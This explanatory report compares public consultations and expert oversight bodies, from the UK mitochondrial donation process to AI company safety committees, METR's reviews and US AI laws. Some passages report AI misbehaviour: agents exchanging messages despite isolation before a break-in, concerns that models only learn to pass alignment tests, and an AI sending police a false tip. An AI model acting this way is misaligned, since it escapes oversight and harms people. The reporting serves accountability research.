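The HFEA consulted the public in five ways. It held workshops in three cities, where groups of about 30 people met, learned about the techniques and then met again. It surveyed a representative sample of 979 people and held two open meetings, which 92 people attended. Seven people affected by mitochondrial disease, either directly or through their families, gave their views in a focus group and an interview. The HFEA also put an open questionnaire online and got 1,836 responses. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) independently assessed all five methods in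 *Evaluation of the project*.

The results depended on the method. *Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015) reports general support for the treatment if it was safe and well regulated, and more than half of people surveyed felt positive about it. Only the online questionnaire showed slightly more opposition than support. Its respondents chose to take part, so this is the bias one would expect from an open consultation. If the HFEA had relied on the questionnaire alone, it would have told ministers that the public leaned against the treatment.

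England's Chief Medical Officer cited the public's conditional support in June 2013, when she announced that the government would go ahead. Scientists had described the evidence, but Parliament still had to decide whether there was enough of it. On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, according to UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). In the House of Lords, Lord Deben proposed waiting until a committee of both houses had reported on matters including the procedures' safety, but the Lords defeated his amendment by 280 votes to 48, according to UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015).

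Mitochondrial donation has since been used slowly and under close supervision. The HFEA considers each patient separately and had approved 35 by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). In *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) report that 22 women had started or completed the procedure and that eight children had been born, all healthy at birth.

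The public's effect on the decision is harder to judge. Humphris-Bach calls the public's views "crucial", but she worked for Sciencewise, the programme that helped pay for the consultation. Some workshop participants in Cardiff doubted that their opinions would make any difference. The scientists and the public both gave a cautious yes, so nobody knows what ministers would have done if one group had said no.

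The question was also unusually easy to divide between experts and the public. Scientists can study whether an embryo develops normally, and people don't need the result to discuss whether a child should have DNA from three people. Members of the public could make their support conditional on safety and leave the panel to judge whether that condition was met.

The UK's decision applied only in the UK. In *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) summarises an investigation by the journal *Nature* that found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering the technique to people without mitochondrial disease. The clinics promote it as a way to make IVF more successful, but there is hardly any evidence that it does.

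### Experts serving citizens: the French climate convention

France created the Citizens' Convention on Climate in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began in November 2018, partly against a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron announced the citizens' assembly and promised to pass its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly to the government. The prime minister asked its 150 members to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

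Researchers sat in on the sessions of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate and surveyed its members. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers began with 300,000 random telephone numbers and filled quotas from the people who were willing to come. They did not select for opinions on climate change, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the French population as a whole. The convention first met in October 2019. Strikes and then the pandemic delayed its seventh session, when members voted on the proposals, until June 2020. The convention cost €6.7 million.

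Facilitators collected the members' ideas. Between sessions, a group of 19 technical advisers assessed them and six legal advisers rewrote them as draft laws, which the members revised at the next session. The members eventually approved 149 proposals, including compulsory renovation of buildings by 2040, a new crime of "ecocide" and a lower speed limit on motorways. They rejected only a 28-hour working week. But they had to vote on the proposals in blocks, and the researchers think this raised approval, because nobody could reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block.

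Some members felt that the experts were steering them. Ter-Minassian, citing research by Gaborit and colleagues, says this happened particularly when expert advice conflicted with the members' own priorities.

The observers saw some of this themselves. Experts sometimes pushed for certain measures or dismissed others, and the facilitators did not always step in. One of the convention's chairs spoke as an expert. The organisers did not act on several requests from members to hear particular speakers, and the experts they invited had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. The organisers also divided the work into five themes that mostly concerned energy demand, which left nuclear power largely undiscussed.

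On other occasions the members clearly resisted. When economists came to discuss the carbon tax, a few members interrupted to say that they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. The convention dropped the subject, although 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey at the first session had supported raising the tax. Some proposals, such as the lower speed limit, differed greatly from what most of the experts had suggested. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members kept control of their proposals. The carbon tax episode supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that members controlled the choice of themes, because they may not notice what an agenda leaves out.

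The members got too little help from experts in one respect. Nobody calculated whether the 149 proposals would together achieve the 40% cut. The technical advisers rated the effect of each block of proposals on a rough scale from low to high, and the members saw these ratings only days before the final vote.

A week after that vote, Macron accepted 146 proposals and rejected three, which would have changed the preamble of the constitution, taxed company dividends at 4% and lowered the motorway speed limit. The government then rewrote many of the accepted proposals in a single bill. The government itself estimated that the bill would deliver between half and two-thirds of the target, and France's High Council on Climate suggested that even this was too high. Parliament passed the law in July 2021. According to Ter-Minassian, it weakened several key proposals, and most of the 149 never took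 effect in their original form.

The members met once more in February 2021 to judge the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them seem to have voted zero on everything in protest, which lowered the average. But the members gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6 out of 10 for their potential to improve democracy.

The convention's members had also passed up a chance to put pressure on the government. The prime minister had allowed them to recommend referendums, but they voted against holding any on their technical proposals. Some thought the public would be less well informed than they were, or would simply vote for or against Macron. In the researchers' survey of the French population, more than 65% supported each of the measures the convention considered for a referendum. Yet 74% of respondents who had heard of the convention by autumn 2020 doubted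 that its members were representative.

### Did the order of work matter?

The Cambridge board started with a finished set of rules and a narrow question. This made its advice easy to use, because the council could add a few safeguards to an existing document. It also limited what the board could discuss. Its members wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their task, so nobody asked them whether scientists should be altering genes at all. Participants in the UK consultation were asked that kind of question, but they had no say in what the scientists studied. The French members had the most freedom to propose something new, but the government weakened much of what they proposed.

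Three cases are too few to show that governments ignore citizens who have more freedom, especially since these cases differed in other ways. The French proposals would have affected almost every household and company, while the Cambridge rules affected a few laboratories and the British ones a small number of patients. Cambridge's council could also pass the board's recommendations itself, whereas Macron's promise depended partly on parliament.

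### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A few private companies develop most advanced AI, while the scientists at Asilomar worked largely in universities that relied on public grants. Biogen's experience shows that citizens can also influence private companies when those companies need something from them, such as the permits, sewers and site near MIT that Biogen needed. A city has less influence over an AI developer, which can serve the city's residents from a data centre in another country. Even in biotechnology, some Californian firms chose their locations to avoid local rules.

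AI also changes faster than the research Cambridge regulated. The city wrote its 1977 ordinance for experiments that generally used less than 10 litres of bacterial culture. Companies wanted to work with at least ten times as much, and the council passed new rules for them in 1981. Four years is long enough for many generations of AI models. But Cambridge had a permanent committee, which could take up a new question without anyone designing the process again.

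The most important difference is that many people already use AI. The scientists at Asilomar noted that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, and HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation* (2015) says no clinic in the world had offered the treatment. A moratorium in Cambridge and a legal ban in the UK meant little could go wrong while people deliberated. Citizens discussing AI have no such pause unless a government or the developers agree to one.

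Of the three cases, the French convention is the closest to AI in this respect, because its members proposed limits on cars, homes and food that people already relied on. The proposal to lower the speed limit shows how difficult that can be. It won only 60% of the convention's votes, far fewer than any other approved block, and Macron rejected it because an earlier reduction had helped set off the Yellow Vest protests.

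## How are expert safety bodies organised, and can they stop anything?

In 1976 the city council in Cambridge could forbid an experiment, but US federal law gives no regulator similar power over the release of an AI model. The people best placed to stop a release therefore work for or with the company that built the model. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee of board members, which oversees the release decisions described earlier. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose members of the company's board. Both companies also work with outside evaluators, the most prominent of which is METR, a nonprofit in California.

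The table compares these bodies on five points. METR appears twice because its terms at Anthropic changed in October 2026.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | METR at Anthropic, old terms | METR at Anthropic, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Its members sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | Anthropic engages it | Anthropic engages it |
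| Who pays? | OpenAI must provide money and staff | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Mainly donors | Mainly donors |
| What may it see? | Leadership's briefings and reports on tests | Notice of major corporate changes | Whatever Anthropic shares for a given review | Much of what an employee sees |
| What may it publish? | No known duty to publish | No known duty to publish | A review that Anthropic can veto or cut | Its findings, after any cuts Anthropic requires |
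| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only through the directors it appoints | No | No |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee gained its main power in September 2024, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it and the full board authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other three members were the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former chief lawyer at Sony, so this was an expert body only in a broad sense. Kolter said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee's remit covers ordinary product safety as well as threats to humanity's existence.

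Since October 2025 the committee's power has been backed by commitments to two state attorneys general, which OpenAI can't drop as easily as it could rewrite a company policy. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a social mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can demand safeguards or halt a release. When making safety decisions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' earnings.

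Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He said the company hadn't pushed back. OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved or what changed during the delays, and the public might never have heard about them without the lawsuit.

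The weak point is the members' access to information. They work part-time, company leaders brief them, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who doesn't sit on the company's board. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second such director within a year, and OpenAI had not named one by September 2026.

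The break-in at Hugging Face shows what the committee might miss. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack followed in July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. The models had not been released, so a veto over releases would have come too late.

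### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's power is less direct. Anthropic says the Trust selects directors and advises the board and company leaders on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. When the company announced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually appoint a majority of the board. It also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change these rules without the trustees' consent. That was the design before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

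Trustees who thought a model was too dangerous to release couldn't block it themselves. They could advise the board to do so, and if it refused, they could try to appoint directors who would listen. This might change the company over several years, but it is too slow for a decision due within days. The Trust has also recruited people more for their experience in law, government and international affairs than for any ability to test a model. In Dahl's terms, it is closer to a group of guardians chosen for moral knowledge than to an expert safety body.

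### Google's short-lived council

An outside council without formal power can disappear quickly. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI and other technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council.

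Google had presented the council as a source of expertise, but its employees thought that giving someone a seat implied that the person's values should count. The quarrel was over those values and had little to do with anyone's technical knowledge. Nobody had agreed on how to choose members based on their values.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. In the August 2026 report, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

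The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

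The reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict. The risk may stay low as models improve if it is low because safeguards work, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, each improvement makes the verdict less reliable. Someone who saw only the words "low risk" would miss this distinction, and someone who read the public report would also have overestimated the monitoring.

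The review came out on 20 October and covered the situation in July, so it was too late to affect the models it discussed. It also left Anthropic to decide how much risk would have been too much.

METR had been blunter about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

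### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in an essay that called for slower AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. He wanted every frontier developer to make the same promise. That month Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House accord, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's embedded evaluators started in November.

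Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

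Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, evaluators can study that information and tell the public what they conclude. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has given up its veto over METR's findings, but it can still require cuts.

The first results showed how much that exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts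 and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The October review drew on a single document, and Anthropic cut nothing. The November assessment drew on far more material, but readers could check far less of it. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, and helping rivals speed up could itself be dangerous. Even so, the cuts leave readers relying on METR's word, which is better than relying on Anthropic's only if METR is competent and independent.

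Secrecy doesn't always interfere this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside their companies could operate outside human control. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions.

Deeper access also led METR to disagree with Anthropic on a point that would have been hard to reach from outside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A warning threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model reaches it, and METR raised the possibility about four months after these models may have done so.

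### Are these evaluators independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR also openly acknowledges its close ties to the industry. Some of its staff are friends with employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

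Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator. A bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes her questions, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

Part of this criticism is out of date, since Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto. METR has also repeatedly published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which counts against the idea that friendship has made it timid. It has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially or operationally.

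The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and a developer could replace a harsh evaluator with a gentler one. METR also judged the July models against a warning threshold that Anthropic had written. METR can tell the public if Anthropic misreads that threshold, but it can't change the threshold as Anthropic can. If a standard is lax, even an honest evaluator will approve models that a stricter standard would stop.

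In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI researcher Cotra (2026) points out that even a government auditor would have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. They report good scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing", and wants the evidence made public so that people can develop proper standards.

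Her proposal conflicts with the cuts to METR's November assessment. METR says that much of the most informative evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and other researchers can't find mistakes in METR's interpretation if they can't see that evidence. Publishing the methods would be an obvious first step where the results have to stay secret. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

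### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

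1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

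This resembles the way large companies control their finances, and it deals with one weakness of OpenAI's committee, because a board that hears directly from an outside auditor depends less on what executives choose to mention. But the accord does not let the auditor hold back a model. It adds no legal requirements, and the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves and that it was hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

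The companies agreed to a set of deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

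The deadline for auditors falls a month before the deadline for standards, so a company may hire an auditor before it has decided what the auditor should check. And because the standards are internal, the same problem arises as with METR and the warning threshold. Still, the dates make the promises easier to test, because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, see this as part of a national structure in which AI companies regulate themselves and potentially each other, with little government monitoring. Competitors know the technology well enough to spot a weak safety argument, and each has an interest in stopping rivals from neglecting safety. But they also share an interest in standards that none of them finds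 too expensive.

The US government does make some demands of AI companies. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and interacted improperly with government websites, the administration's AI task force said that companies had to report such incidents and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", although the president had endorsed a voluntary system only weeks earlier.

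### What the law requires, and what it might

Under the accord, hiring an auditor is only a promise, but Illinois will make it a legal duty. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a state law signed in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any US state. But the audits don't begin until 2028, a long wait when a developer can release several models in a year, and the requirement does not itself give anyone the power to block a release.

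Other states require disclosure. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). These rules let outsiders hold a company to its published commitments, but they also give the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for work with outside testers, but its newer Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". Because OpenAI risks penalties in California for breaking the newer document, Not For Private Gain regards it as a retreat, although the older framework remains in effect.

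Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how the regulator would work:

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
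| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harm their models cause |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a model. At OpenAI, a release can go ahead unless the leadership or the committee stops it, so a committee that hears about a problem too late has in effect approved the release. Requiring approval protects the public better when evidence is missing, but a slow or understaffed regulator could also delay a useful and harmless model.

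The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banking. Its evaluators would do work much like METR's, but they would answer to the government, and a company couldn't dismiss them. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

None of the three bills was law by 4 December 2026. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The European Union already has a version of what the bills propose, in which a Scientific Panel of independent experts advises a regulator that can restrict a model's sale.

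Trump doubts that outsiders can understand such complex models. That is a fair objection to a badly staffed regulator, but it is less convincing against outside oversight in general, because METR's team found reasons to question Anthropic's reading of its own warning threshold within weeks of starting work inside the company. The team lacked the authority to act on them.

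## How is public input on AI gathered, and does it change decisions?

METR's staff could look inside Anthropic before giving an opinion, but members of the public mostly rely on what an organiser tells them and what they already know. They can't stop a release either. Companies and governments have still asked for their views on AI many times since 2023, often through deliberative polls and open consultations, and in one American county through a citizens' assembly. It is easy to find out what people said, but much harder to find a decision that changed as a result.

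### The steps of a deliberative poll

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI, some of them with Meta, the owner of Facebook. One from November 2025 concerned AI glasses, which can process and record the wearer's surroundings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The organisers recruited 319 people who together resembled the US population in sex, age, education and type of neighbourhood. They also recruited a control group.
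2. Both groups took a survey about a set of proposals, such as letting the glasses decide by themselves what to record.
3. The participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had vetted these materials. Participants could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing, and 56.5% did.
4. They met by video in small groups. Software ran the meetings. It kept a queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk, stepped in when someone was rude and moved the group on to the next proposal.
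5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everybody. The event alternated between small groups and these panels.
6. Both groups took the survey again. The control group had received no briefing and held no discussions.

The control group matters because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the event. If support for a proposal rises by 13 points among the participants and by 3 points in the control group, perhaps because of a news story, the event explains about 10 points of the rise. Without a control group, the organisers would credit it with all 13. However, the comparison can't show whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants changed people's minds.

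The table gives some of the results for AI glasses. People who placed themselves in the middle make up the rest of each total.

| Proposal | Support, before → after | Opposition, before → after | No opinion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves what to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
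| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |
| There are no rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |

Some of these shifts came from participants changing their minds, and others from undecided participants forming an opinion. Support for having no rules in public fell by 11.5 points while opposition rose by 16.6, so some participants must have abandoned their initial view. Support for government rules rose by 7.3 points, but the share with no opinion fell by 7.4, and the average rating of the proposal hardly moved. A company or campaigner could therefore make the accurate but misleading claim that deliberation had increased support for government rules.

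Participants also came to view AI itself more favourably. The share who said it had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38.2% before the discussions to 47.2% afterwards. The lab found a rise in all ten national samples from its forums between 2023 and 2025, ranging from 1 point in South Africa to nearly 12 in Turkey. People may have learned about uses they hadn't known about. But Meta organised these forums, and a briefing that leaned slightly towards the technology would have had the same effect. A control group can't separate these explanations, because it gets no briefing. The main protection against a slanted briefing is the committee that vets it.

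### A forum for a whole industry

In the same month the lab held a larger event on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from India and the United States took part, and six companies joined in: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

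Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During discussion, they became more open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred an agent to ask about their customs instead of guessing from their location or language, and that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

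An ordinary survey had found similar views. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports answers from more than a thousand people in several regions of the world, which the nonprofit fed into the forum. About eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes situations, even if this makes it slower. Deliberation seems to have added the conditions under which people would relax this preference. Those conditions are more useful to a designer than a plain yes or no, but they leave many choices open. Somebody at PayPal still has to decide how large a payment must be before the agent asks, and a user who gets forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

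### Testing a state law

Companies don't always choose the subject. In October 2025 the same lab held a deliberative poll on a 2024 Colorado law. The law regulates predictive algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, health care or housing, and doesn't deal with chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed what rights consumers should have and what the law should require of companies that develop or use these algorithms.

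The Colorado group, with 52 people, is small for estimating statewide opinion. If 50% of a random sample that size support a proposal, the true figure in the state could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. For a sample of 202, the range is about 43% to 57%. The lab can measure changes in opinion more precisely than levels of support because the same people answer twice, but a legislator would learn little from the group about whether most Coloradans support a clause.

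Five months later, in March 2026, a policy group whose members included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a new version of the law, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The Trump administration had criticised the law, and others blamed it for driving technology companies away. Birkeland (2026), in *AI policy group makes recommendations*, quotes Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, who wanted consumers to know about a decision and have a chance to correct it. Participants in the Stanford poll had also discussed consumer rights, but this isn't evidence that they influenced him or the group, because any serious debate about the law would have included the subject.

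### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to support a citizens' assembly to advise on how the county government should use AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Local reporters had found city officials in Washington State using ChatGPT to write speeches, policy documents and replies to residents, often without clear rules. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

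The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains that the organisers posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a balanced group of 40 from those who replied. They also had about 250 invitations hand-delivered to social services to reach people without a permanent address. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* says 32 people came on the first day and 29 stayed to make the final recommendations. More than a quarter of the sample was missing by the end, so the organisers could no longer be sure it matched the county's population. Each participant received $500 for about 40 hours of work, or $12.50 an hour.

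KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the residents' meetings, which took place over three weekends in May and June 2026. On the first weekend, residents questioned experts in technology, law and government and saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate readers and software that suggests questions to emergency call operators. Some were surprised that the county had adopted so many tools before asking them. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get past an AI operator that was slow to understand, and began to draft proposals.

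One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found wrong more than 15% of the time. Others preferred 5%. The participants had no trouble debating this risk threshold, although some had arrived without knowing what a large language model was. They could have gone further with help from specialists. A 5% error rate may be tolerable in software that sorts emails but disastrous in software that assists emergency operators, so a single figure for every system is probably the wrong kind of rule.

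On the third weekend the participants edited the proposals and voted on them anonymously by phone. A proposal needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. The assembly wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, a human to make every final decision, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. It also wanted a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk and plan its audits.

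An 80% threshold favors wording that few people object to. More than 95% of the group agreed that the county "should consider the current and future budget implications", which any county would say it already does. A more specific proposal, to use AI as a tool for employees and never to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 people voted, it received 23 votes and needed 24.

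Some participants complained about the limits of the task. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that they had to focus on the question the council had asked and on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The participants also never heard from county staff. The county executive kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nate Nehring, one of the council members behind the project, had recommended sending some.

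### What the county did next

According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals. The Herald had reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out, which it wouldn't, and why. This promise is stronger than those made in most consultations, but weaker than the one Macron made to the French climate convention.

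Members of the assembly presented their report on 8 July. The council recognised their work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* later announced a public discussion of the project for 2 November, with two council members among the speakers. It mentioned the 35 recommendations but no law or policy resulting from them. Council member Jared Mead had warned in June that his colleagues probably couldn't adopt everything. He also said it would be a disappointment if they filed the recommendations away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*).

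In late June the council did act quickly on another matter, approving an emergency pause of at least six months on the development of data centres (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). This doesn't show that the assembly influenced the council. The assembly had voted less than three weeks earlier, but the council hadn't yet received its report, and facilitators had kept data centres at the margins of its discussions. If anything, the timing suggests that the organisers were too cautious about what the county could control.

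### Who answers an open consultation

Governments hold open consultations far more often than assemblies or deliberative polls. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three open consultations on AI, asking who replied and whether the government showed any sign of using the replies.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Advanced AI models that anyone can download | A draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | A discussion paper on responsible AI |
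| Time to reply | Five weeks in early 2024 | Nine days in early 2024 | Nine weeks in mid-2023 |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published replies) |
| What the government did with the replies | An official said the agency had "listened to concerns" | The ministry said they had "improved" the roadmap | It published a report linking concerns to planned measures |

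Australia's consultation got 510 replies, and Stanford's industry forum had 503 participants. Aaronson and Moreno stress how few people replied in each country. The respondents also decided for themselves whether to take part, which is a bigger problem than their small number.

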